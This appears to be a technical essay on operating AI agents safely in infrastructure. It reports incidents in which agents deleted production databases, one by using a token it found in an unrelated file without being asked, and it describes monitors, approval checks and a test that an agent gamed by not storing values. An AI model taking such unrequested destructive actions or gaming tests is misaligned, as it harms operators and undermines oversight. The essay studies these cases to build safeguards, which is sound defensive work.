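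The founder is Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched login details. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway. It needed an API token, which works as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

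Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single request, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

Crane said the volume also contained its own backups, so the deletion removed them too, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

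Railway did recover the data. Crane announced this on Sunday, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), and Railway's chief executive confirmed that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, says the company recovered using the three-month-old copy, but that copy seems to have been a stopgap. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the request.

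Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, though no one had told it to delete anything. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. The delete request had also removed the entries for the backups, so they looked unavailable to the customer.

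Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower types existed but the process of creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to one project or one environment, such as staging, but mentions none that limit what a token can do there. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but one limited to production, for managing the live domains, might have.

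Crane and Railway also disagree about blame. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes a social media reply in which Crane had already rejected that kind of criticism: "Didn't give it access, it found it." Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so the account of Cursor's part in the deletion is largely Crane's.

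Railway handled the same deletion differently depending on how the request was made. When a user deleted a volume through the website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, during which the user could cancel the deletion. The agent's request went through an older route that erased the volume at once. A team that had tested deletion only on the website would have graded it as reversible, so a team's list of actions needs a separate entry for each route an agent can use to perform an action. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

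### Identities and credentials

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set a rule at Google that agents must not use their developers' standing, human-like credentials, which stay valid even when no one needs them. Engineers tend to collect such access over the years because they may need it in an emergency, and an agent that uses an engineer's login gets all of it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that one mistaken prompt could then bring down infrastructure that serves users worldwide. Under the rule, each agent has its own identity and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them.

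A separate identity also lets other systems tell agents from people, so they can reserve certain actions for people and their logs show which agent made a change. Railway's system did not make this distinction at PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that it handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from an engineer's command line or an automated release process.

Credentials can be narrow, short-lived or both. In the router network, an agent might receive one that permits a single type of change at a single site and expires after 30 minutes. The narrow scope limits the damage the agent can do during the task. The expiry limits how long a forgotten copy remains dangerous, but it does little during the task, since 30 minutes is enough for a nine-second deletion. An expiry might have protected PocketOS, though, because the token was left over from other work and could have expired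 before the agent found it.

Railway now directs agents to a connection service that issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project among those the user chose, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

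The PocketOS agent gained the power to delete from a credential in a file it read, so read access needs limits too. An agent that can read every file on a machine can read every password stored in those files. The company can instead give credentials to a separate program that makes approved requests for the agent without showing it the credentials.

Test and production systems also need separate credentials. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production. Chandler describes a similar loss a month earlier at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was building a new website on the same infrastructure as the live course platform. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the production database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within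 24 hours.

Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. He later wrote that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as tasks he could delegate, which removed the last layer of safety. Chandler reports that Grigorev then turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon and improved his backups, none of which changed the agent itself.

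### Written instructions

An operator can also tell the agent in writing what it must not do. The instruction becomes part of the model's context and can make a forbidden command less likely, but the model can still produce it. If the agent's credential doesn't permit the command, the receiving system rejects it.

PocketOS had written rules in place. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, and many news reports repeated it. But a plausible explanation written afterward is weak evidence of what led to the action, because a model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

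The rule quoted in that text forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, not git. The deletion therefore violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. A written rule can fail because an agent doesn't follow it or because its author didn't foresee the case, and a credential that can't delete volumes protects against both.

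Limits built into the agent's own software can fail as well. Crane says that Cursor promotes a planning mode in which the agent can only read until the user approves its plan. By his account, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in this mode in December 2025, after an agent deleted files even though the user had told it to run nothing. Enforcing a limit in the system that receives the command is therefore safer, because a fault in the agent's software can't remove it there.

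Crane likewise writes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing," referring to the standing instructions a model receives. He wants limits enforced in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and require that no infrastructure tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever uses it. This requirement also protects against an engineer's typing mistake.

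Instructions are still useful for guidance that permissions can't express, such as preferring the spare link to a restart. They may also reduce how often the agent attempts something the system has to reject.

### Google's autonomy levels

Besides grading single actions, an organisation can grade how much of the whole job happens without a person. Google's scale has five levels:

| Level | Investigating | Approving | Carrying out | Directing a series of steps |
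|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google's paper is slightly inconsistent about L0. Its table shows software monitoring the systems even at that level, but its text says people do everything.

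The largest change in risk comes between L2 and L3, where the system stops needing a person's approval. Google permits L3 only for specific, well-defined situations. At L4 the system would also plan its own steps, watch their effects and try something else if they didn't work. Google's AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

Other organisations use different scales. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) describes one from TM Forum, a telecoms industry body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A supplier that advertises "Level 4" should therefore say which scale it means.

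One agent can work at different levels for different actions. In the router network, it would move traffic to a spare link at L3 and restart a router at L2. If Google's control software finds that an L3 action has become unusually risky, it sends that request to a person for approval, as at L2. No level forbids an action outright, so even a fully autonomous agent needs a separate list of actions that its credentials don't allow.

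Papapanagiotou and colleagues report sizeable benefits at L1, where the software investigates but a person decides and acts. Google's Incident Hypothesis tool gives the engineer on duty a single likely cause and suggests ways to check it. Google compared incidents with and without this help and found that it cut the average time to mitigate, or stop the harm to users, by 10%. Another tool, Investigation Dashboards, gathers the relevant evidence for each incident on one page and runs many automatic checks in parallel. Google credits it with a reduction of roughly 44%.

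A 10% reduction would shorten a one-hour incident to 54 minutes, and a 44% reduction would shorten it to about 34 minutes. Both figures are Google's own, and the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. The larger figure covers only the incidents that the dashboards support, which may be easier to speed up than the rest. The paper also doesn't say whether that figure came from a controlled comparison. Even so, the results suggest that a company can benefit considerably from an agent before letting it change anything.

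### Broad and narrow tools

A company that lets an agent make changes must choose which tools the agent uses to make them. A raw shell accepts any command, while a narrow tool accepts only certain requests, such as "connect this site to that customer's network", which ordinary software turns into commands. Bracciale and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on an emulated network of about 25 nodes, which they filled with existing services so that a careless change could damage something. They kept the model, the tasks and the maximum number of steps the same and varied only the tools.

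In one task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's live 25-site network, move two others and remove one. With the raw shell, it failed in all six attempts, typically setting up about 85% of the required connections. With a high-level tool that took a structured request, checked the result and undid failed changes, it succeeded in all six.

Both versions ran from the same six starting conditions, which makes the small sample more informative. If the two tools were equally good, each pair with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all six would favour the same tool is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This is reasonable evidence of a difference on that task, but it comes from one model and is a poor guide to the size of the difference elsewhere.

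The high-level tool also took only three steps and about 42,000 tokens, compared with 40 steps and about 375,000 tokens for the shell. However, the shell's attempts ended at the 40-step limit, so nobody knows how many steps or tokens a successful one would have taken.

Smaller restrictions gave less clear results. In a simpler task, setting up a new service, the agent succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts with the raw shell, 7 of 20 with a version that allowed only configuration commands, and 11 of 20 when the researchers also blocked certain destructive commands. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance. Bracciale and colleagues treat the last improvement as noise, since blocking commands can prevent damage without helping an agent solve a task.

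When the researchers repeated the simpler task with deliberate network faults, the high-level tool succeeded in all four attempts and the raw shell in none. Part of that advantage probably came from the test's design, because the high-level tool could act without examining the damaged network, while the agent in the shell had to read it to choose each command. The high-level tool also benefited from engineering that the shell lacked, and the pilot can't separate these effects.

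The high-level tool made the agent more likely to succeed, but even with the raw shell, the agent did no damage to other customers' services in any of the tests. Bracciale and colleagues say this is because the agent tended to abandon a task it couldn't complete, and because the network kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake in one table couldn't affect another. Services that share one set of rules, such as a common firewall, would lack this protection, and the researchers plan to test them next.

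The absence of damage is also limited evidence of safety. By the researchers' rule of thumb, n runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 20 clean runs, the rate could still be 15%. Their target for a live network is about one damaging run in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to demonstrate. An unfinished change also counted as free of damage if existing services kept working, although the customer who requested it might consider the failure to finish damaging.

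Narrow tools prevent some useful work as well as harmful work. Bracciale and colleagues note that a structured request can't express a setting its designers didn't anticipate, and that an agent closer to the device might do better at tasks like fine-tuning routes. An agent that can only shift traffic and add capacity can diagnose an unfamiliar fault but may not be able to repair it.

When a fault lies outside AI Operator's limits, the system calls an engineer and passes on its investigation, so the engineer doesn't start from scratch. Suppose an agent can repair eight faults in ten with narrow tools and nine with a raw shell. The shell saves an engineer one repair in ten, but the company accepts its full blast radius on all ten. That is a poor trade in production and may be a good one on a test network that the team can rebuild in minutes.

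Narrow tools also cost money to build, which Google can afford more easily than a company the size of PocketOS. A bug in a shared tool can cause errors in every agent that uses it. And if the tools are too restrictive, engineers under pressure may get a job done by giving the agent a broad credential that bypasses the tools' limits.

Limiting what the agent can see has different tradeoffs from limiting what it can change. Bracciale and colleagues cite OperAID, a test of agents that repair faults in mobile-network software. In that test, read-only observation tools raised the success rate from 11% to 61%. Broad read access, with credentials hidden, can therefore help the agent a great deal without adding to what it can break.

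A team can start by giving the agent broad read access and a few narrow tools for making changes, then log every request the tools reject. If the agent submits twenty requests in a month to clear a full disk, an engineer can build a tool for that job and grade it like any other action.

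## Testing a change before it reaches production

An agent with narrow permissions can still propose a bad change, because a permitted command may contain the wrong address or follow from a wrong diagnosis. Before the change reaches production, a team can look for such errors by examining the text of the commands, calculating their effects, or running them on a copy of the network. The checks that take the least work usually come first, because a team doesn't need a copy of the network to find a misspelt command.

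### Two kinds of sandbox

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for two different things. One is an execution environment, usually a container or a virtual machine with its own files, that restricts what the agent's process can reach. The process can't open files outside the environment, and a network filter lets it send traffic only to listed addresses. If the PocketOS agent had worked in an environment that didn't contain the file with the token, it could not have found the token there. But the filter doesn't change the traffic it allows, so if the list includes a production router and the agent has a credential for it, a wrong command reaches that router just as it would without the sandbox.

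The other kind of sandbox is a replica, a copy of production where the team can test a proposed change without affecting the real system. *Reproducible Research in Network Modeling* (2026) describes Containerlab, a tool from Nokia that builds a replica network from a text file listing its layout. The devices run in containers, and a companion package can put a virtual machine inside a container so that the replica can run many router makers' own operating systems. The replica can also include databases, monitoring systems and test equipment.

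*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) connects a language model to a replica of this kind. The model submits a configuration through a narrow interface. Separate software builds the network, applies the configuration, and tests whether neighbouring routers connect and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. It returns a pass or fail result and a report, which the model uses for its next attempt. After a failure, the software clears and rebuilds the replica so that leftovers from one attempt can't affect the next.

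Restricting an agent's actions and testing it on an emulated network work well together. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined them by giving agents only five actions on emulated networks: read a device's configuration, apply commands, run a diagnostic, wait and submit. The emulation made the agents' mistakes harmless. If the same five actions were connected to live routers, an agent's mistakes would affect users.

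### Syntax, policy rules and dry runs

Suppose the company with 400 routers is retiring a group of old servers and asks its agent to block every site's access to them. Each router has an access list, an ordered list of rules that permit or deny traffic. The router applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest. The agent adds one line at the top, so that the list at the first site looks like this:

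| Line | Action | From | To | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (new) | Deny | 10.1.0.0/16 (the whole site) | 10.9.0.0/24 (the old servers) | Any |
| 10 | Permit | 10.1.5.0/24 (the shop's tills) | 10.9.0.20 (the payment server) | 443 |
| 20 | Permit | Any | Any | Any |

In this notation, 10.1.0.0/16 means every address that begins with 10.1, and 10.1.5.0/24 means every one that begins with 10.1.5. The payment server is still in use, but its address is among those of the old servers. Traffic from the tills now matches line 5, so the router never reaches line 10 and the shop can't take card payments.

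A syntax check tests whether the device can read the commands. It catches misspelt commands, missing values and lines in the wrong place. The new line passes this check, which does not test what the commands would do.

In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), only a third of a model's outputs for a data-centre network had valid syntax at first. An automatic syntax checker sent the errors back to the model, which corrected 87.5% of them within five rounds. But with the checker and no information about the network's current state, the model produced no correct configurations. Accuracy rose to 46% when the system also retrieved the relevant state, and to 77% when the model first described that state in ordinary language. Those percentages match 6 and 10 correct out of 13, so the test may have been very small.

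Policy rules are an organisation's requirements, written in a form that software can check. One might require every router to keep a route for engineers' access, and another might forbid an agent from changing more than one site at a time. These rules catch a forbidden change even when the agent gives a persuasive reason for it. But they miss any harm that no rule covers, so the new line passes unless a rule mentions the payment server.

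Software can also compare a change with the request behind it. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, define an "intrinsic check" as a simple, deterministic test that every correct answer must pass:

correct → passes the check, and therefore fails the check → incorrect

Failing a check proves that an answer is wrong, but some wrong answers still pass. In one task, small language models translated written network requirements into formal rules. A 49-line program checked whether every location and address in the output appeared in the request, and whether the number of rules roughly matched the number of requirements. This catches invented addresses and large omissions, but 5.6% of the translations it accepted were wrong. Among the log-message templates that a looser check accepted, between 14% and 30% were wrong. The new access-list line would pass this kind of check, because the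 request named the old servers' addresses.

The next check is a dry run, which shows what an action would change without changing it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require one from every system that Google's agents use, so that software and human reviewers can see the predicted result first. Some routers similarly hold a proposed configuration separately and list how it differs from the running one. A dry run catches a command aimed at the wrong device, or a change to 400 routers when the request was for one. For the new line, it would show one addition to an access list, which is accurate and looks harmless.

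A dry run's prediction may also be wrong if the tool has incorrect information about the system, or if someone changes the system before the real run.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

Wrong information of this kind led Alexey Grigorev's agent to delete the DataTalks.Club database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he posted as alexeyondata, dates the deletion to February 26, 2026. News coverage followed in March.

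Terraform, the program his agent was running, keeps a state file that lists the systems it manages. Its "plan" command is a dry run. It compares the state file with a written description of the systems the user wants, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. "Apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes the systems in the state file.

Grigorev had added his new website to the Terraform set-up that ran the live course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate. He had also moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of any existing system, so its plan would create everything from scratch. Grigorev let the agent run and apply the plan without reviewing it himself. He stopped the run when he saw a long list of new systems, but Terraform had already created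 some duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent then proposed deleting the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, on the grounds that Terraform had created them. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue. The command deleted the platform's network, servers, automatic backups and database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

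Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. By Grigorev's account, that mistake caused the duplicates, which did not harm the database. The deletion also required the swapped state file and a "destroy" command whose targets nobody had reviewed. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation. The list would have included the production database. A policy rule against deleting any database would have stopped the command without anyone having to read the list.

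In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he teaches Terraform, but his expertise did not prevent the error. He now keeps the state file in shared storage so that it can't be lost when he changes laptops. He also reads each plan and runs the Terraform commands himself instead of letting agents run them.

### Checking reachability with Batfish

A network verifier calculates what a change would do to traffic. Batfish, an open-source verifier, reads the configuration files of a network's devices and converts them into a common form, even if the devices come from different makers. It then simulates how the routers would exchange routes and searches for traffic that would break a stated requirement. It runs on an ordinary computer and doesn't connect to the routers.

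For the new access-list line, the requirement is that every till can reach the payment server on port 443. The verifier treats this traffic as a set and follows it through the list:

1. The required traffic comes from any address beginning with 10.1.5 and goes to 10.9.0.20 on port 443.
2. Line 5 denies everything from addresses beginning with 10.1 to addresses beginning with 10.9.0. All the required traffic falls within that range.
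3. Nothing is left for line 10 to permit, so the requirement fails.

The verifier returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.1.5.7 to 10.9.0.20 on port 443, and reports line 5 as the rule that denies it. If the engineer moves the new line to a position between lines 10 and 20, line 10 permits all the required traffic before the new line is checked, and the verifier finds no counterexample. The other old servers remain blocked.

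The tills' range has 256 addresses, and each connection can use any of 65,536 source ports, which makes about 16.8 million combinations. The verifier checks them all at once because it works with ranges, whereas a test connection checks only one. If the new line had denied only the upper half of the tills' addresses, a test from 10.1.5.7 would have succeeded, but the verifier would have returned a till in the upper half.

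Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, use Batfish's "searchFilters" function to check access lists in this way, and a related function for the rules that decide which routes a router accepts or announces. But an access list is only one place where traffic can be blocked, so a full reachability check also has to follow the route from router to router, through every other list on the way, and confirm that replies can get back.

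Batfish can't find a violation of a requirement nobody has given it. If the engineers forgot about the payment server, a search for other blocked traffic would find no problem. Batfish also works from a model of each router, so it can miss a bug in the router's software or an unplugged cable.

### Trying the change in a replica

A replica runs the router's actual software, so it can expose behaviour that a verifier's model leaves out. In one NetConfArena run, the agent adjusted a router's preference for one route and then entered a similar command for another. The router accepted both without an error, but the second command replaced the first because they used the same interface. The agent discovered this only by waiting 30 seconds for the routers to exchange information and then checking which routes they had chosen.

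Testing in a replica of the first site would show that the tills couldn't connect to the payment server, but only if someone had thought to test that connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, which check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. A configuration could pass every test and still break a connection not mentioned in the task. A replica also tends to be much smaller than production, and it has no real customers to overload it.

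### Experiments on generated configurations

Misconfigurations are a major cause of internet outages, according to *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026). Researchers have therefore studied how well language models write configurations and how much feedback from a verifier helps. An early study, *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 alone made elementary errors that could bring a network down. The researchers ran its output through Batfish and other checkers, turned each error report into a plain-language prompt and gave it back to the model. Translating one router's configuration from Cisco's format into Juniper's took about 20 of these automatic prompts, and setting up a policy on seven routers took 12. Each task also took two prompts from a person.

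Some errors persisted despite the feedback. One router was supposed to drop any route that carried at least one of four labels, but GPT-4 wrote a filter that dropped only routes carrying all four. Batfish found a route that the filter wrongly allowed. Showing GPT-4 that route did not help, and a person had to tell the model to put each label in a separate rule. GPT-4 also sometimes fixed one error and introduced another, or brought back an error it had already fixed.

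By 2026, a free chatbot could get a small network right at the first attempt. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gave three chatbots the same prompt and a diagram of six routers, three in each of two connected networks. They received no feedback. Politis then measured how many of the required routes each router had learned:

score = required routes learned ÷ all required routes

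GPT-5.3 scored 1 on all six routers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1 on the two routers that joined the networks and 0.33 on the other four, because its configuration never passed the other network's routes on to them. With the configuration from Mistral's Le Chat, each router learned one route in six. A configuration that omits an instruction, as Gemini's did, is still valid syntax, so finding the error takes a reachability check or a trial.

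One response about one small network is weak evidence for Politis's description of ChatGPT as trustworthy. The score also assumes the routers learn no unwanted routes, so it doesn't drop when a configuration exposes something it shouldn't.

The agents in NetConfArena could inspect the emulated network and correct their own work. Liu and colleagues tested four models on 480 tasks, with each model's extended "thinking" mode on and off. None of the models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking off did best. It passed 96.1% of the tests in an average task, but passed every test in only 85.2% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a company to run itself, completed 4.6% of tasks with thinking off and 9.4% with it on.

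An agent's decision to submit its work was a fairly good sign of a correct result for the strongest model, but a poor one for the weakest. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a correct result in 73.1% of runs and a faulty one in 3.3%, so about 4% of its submissions were faulty. Most of its other runs reached the 20-turn limit. With thinking on, about 83% of Qwen3-8B's submissions were faulty. The stronger agents spent more than half their actions checking the network, while Qwen3-8B spent a much larger share changing it.

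Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate fell to 73.8% with thinking turned on. In some runs, it tried to take several actions at once, received an error message, and submitted the task without configuring anything.

Masood and Nofal's system, Touchstone, combines the answers of seven small models, applies a check, and sends doubtful cases to GPT-5.5. It translated 93.8% of requirements correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best small model alone, and sent 17% of requests to GPT-5.5. On multiple-choice questions about telecoms, which offered nothing to check, Touchstone barely improved on the best small model (78.2% against 78.0%), despite sending 16% of them to GPT-5.5. The checks therefore seem to have helped a good deal, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. GPT-5.5 alone translated 99.2% of the requirements correctly, so the main reasons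 to use the small models are lower cost and keeping sensitive configurations inside the company.

### Google's checks before an action

A change that passes its tests in the morning can be unsafe by the afternoon because conditions have changed, so Google runs a set of checks immediately before an agent acts. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent must send a request to a gateway called Actus rather than run scripts directly on the infrastructure. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into a concrete plan. It then performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress.

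The incident check can stop an agent that is still trying to repair a service after the incident has closed, or one acting on a system with no reported problem. It doesn't test whether the action is the right remedy. For planned work such as the access-list change, an approved change request could serve the same purpose as an open incident.

The search for other actions guards against changes that are safe separately but harmful together, such as an agent restarting one of a site's two routers while an engineer restarts the other. When an agent asks to move traffic away from a group of machines, Google's software also checks that the remaining machines have enough capacity, and it limits how fast such requests can go through across the company. These checks are ordinary deterministic software, so a convincing explanation from the agent doesn't affect the result.

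### Keeping the checker independent

The agent that wrote the access-list line could also write a test for it. Based on the request, it might reasonably test that the site can no longer reach any address beginning with 10.9.0. The faulty line would pass this test, because the test and the line contain the same mistake about the payment server.

Google tries to prevent this by isolating the agent that writes code from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result. This separation helps less if both agents work from the same flawed information. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk when they all share the same incomplete documents. Kim and colleagues found that different models also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

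Three checks that each miss 20% of faulty changes will together let through only 0.8% of them if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they all miss the same changes.

A formal verifier can miss an agent's mistake if the agent also wrote the specification. In a 2025 experiment by Mondal and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote both the routing rule and the formal specification that Batfish checked it against. If GPT-4 had misread the request, both could have been wrong in the same way. Mondal's team therefore had the user read the specification, which is short enough to check by hand when it covers a single rule. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem because a language model had drafted their tests. People reviewed the drafts, and Liu's team ran each test against a known configuration on emulated routers, whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether the model is right about networking.

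Records of real traffic are another independent source of requirements. If the logs show that the tills connect to 10.9.0.20 all day, software can make that connection a requirement, even though neither the agent nor the person who made the request thought of it.

### Outdated replicas and wrong intent

Krentsel and colleagues give two reasons why a change can pass every test and still fail in use. The test environment may differ from the real one (the "model gap"), or the written requirements may differ from what people want (the "requirement gap"). A formal proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that the change meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

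In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values for later retrieval. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value on request. Real users' data would not have followed that pattern, and nobody had written down that the program must keep the values users give it.

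A replica of the production network can become outdated. An engineer may fix a production router in an emergency and forget to update the replica, or a supplier may install new software on only one of them. A test on the replica then shows how a change would have worked on an earlier version of the network. At Cloudflare, the query that caused the November 2025 outage produced a good file until engineers changed the database permissions. In a replica that still had the old permissions, the query would have kept producing good files.

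The team can reduce this drift by rebuilding the replica from production's current configurations before each important test and recording which versions it used. If production changes after the test but before release, the team repeats the test. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend writing down important assumptions and monitoring whether they still hold. The replica will still differ from production in some ways, such as the volume of live traffic. This is one reason to release a change first to a canary, a small part of production.

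A better replica doesn't help if the request was ambiguous. An agent asked to "block the old servers" can't tell from those words whether an existing exception for the payment server should survive. In an ordered list, whether it does depends on where the new rule goes. Such conflicts are common. Mondal and colleagues examined 11,088 access lists on a university network and found that 37.7% contained rules that overlapped and gave opposite instructions. Many of these overlaps are deliberate, such as a narrow exception followed by a general ban. Excluding cases where one rule lies entirely inside another, the share was still 18.6%. In a large cloud company's network, one list had more than 100 pairs of overlapping rules.

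Their prototype, Clarify, has the language model write the new rule without choosing its position. Batfish then finds an example that two possible positions would treat differently, and the user picks the outcome they want. Each answer rules out about half the remaining positions, so choosing among the 101 possible positions in a list with 100 overlapping rules would take at most seven questions. The prototype can't do this yet. It compares only the top and bottom of a list, and it handles rules about routes but can't yet insert access-list entries. The 400 routers would need only one question, whether a till should still be able to reach the payment server, and a shop manager could answer it without reading the configuration.

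## Human approval

A change that passes its tests may still need a person's approval, because some errors are visible only to someone who knows why the change was requested. But whether that person notices a mistake depends on what the approval request covers, what it shows and how many other requests they have already read that day.

### Actions, plans, classes and exceptions

An agent can ask for approval before each action. For the network of 400 routers, this means 400 requests, and the approver can stop the job at any point. However, a single command rarely shows what the agent is trying to achieve, so the approver can easily approve a sensible-looking step in a mistaken plan.

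The agent can instead ask for approval once for a whole plan, such as applying a routing change at ten sites at a time and stopping if any site loses its connection. A plan shows the purpose and order of the work, which makes a wrong diagnosis easier to spot. But the approver hasn't seen the commands, so the software that runs them has to compare each one with the plan and request approval again if one doesn't match.

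A person can also approve a class of actions in advance, such as moving any one site's traffic to its spare link. This saves more time, but the class may be wider than the person realises. For example, users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can run shell commands. A user who wrote one to avoid repeatedly approving a harmless script may therefore also have allowed the agent to delete a database.

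Under the fourth arrangement, the agent acts by default and software picks out the exceptions. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files in the project folder without one because the user can restore earlier versions. A second language model checks most other actions, including shell commands, against what the user asked for. If the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

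For the most damaging actions, an organisation may require two approvers. This doubles the approval work, and the second approver adds little if they rely on the first one's decision. Each approver should decide from the original evidence.

The team also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. For planned work, the software should refuse, since refusing only delays the work. Auto mode does this when it runs without a user to ask, by ending the process. During an outage, refusing can prolong the harm, so the team can authorize the agent in advance to take one small, reversible step, such as moving a site's traffic to its spare link, while the larger request goes to another engineer.

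Approvals should expire. If someone approves a change three hours after the dry run, the software should repeat the dry run and ask again if the result has changed.

### What a request should show

The agent's new access-list line would block the first site's traffic to the old servers but also cut off the shop's tills from the payment server. The agent could present this change in two ways:

| | Poor request | Good request |
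|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | "Block the retired servers" | Add line 5 above line 10 of the access list: deny 10.1.0.0/16 to 10.9.0.0/24, all ports |
| Affected systems | "Site 1" | One router, and all traffic from site 1 to the 256 addresses that begin with 10.9.0 |
| Predicted result | "All tests passed" | Dry run at 09:40: one line added, none removed. Network verifier: line 10, which lets the tills reach the payment server, would no longer match any traffic |
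| Evidence | "Confidence: 98%" | The server team's retirement request, and a traffic log that shows 11 servers idle for 30 days and 2,300 connections to 10.9.0.20 yesterday |
| Way to undo it | "Reversible" | Delete line 5, which takes seconds. Engineers' own access doesn't depend on this list |
| Deadline | None | 12:00 today. Without an answer, the change does not go ahead |

Everything in the poor request could be true. The tests may have passed because nobody wrote one for the tills, and deleting the line would reverse the change. An approver would have to investigate separately to find the error. The good request shows the error in both the predicted result and the evidence. Even someone who can't read an access list can see that the shop used one of the "retired" servers 2,300 times yesterday.

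Most of the information in the good request should come from ordinary software, such as the router's own comparison, the verifier and the traffic log, because an agent that has misunderstood a job will describe the change in terms of that misunderstanding. Similarly, Anthropic gives the model that checks actions in auto mode the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the checker to allow a bad action. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the checker did worse on a test set of actions that exceeded what users had asked for.

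People may still want to know how the agent reached its conclusion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's AI Operator shows each step of its reasoning, and an engineer can comment on a step or redirect the investigation. Another Google tool, AI Alert, gathers background on new alerts and links each finding to its source data. The links help with approval because an engineer can check a claim without trusting the agent's summary of it.

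### The workload

An agent that changes a router every 10 seconds makes 360 proposals an hour. The number of full-time reviewers this requires is:

reviewers = proposals per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

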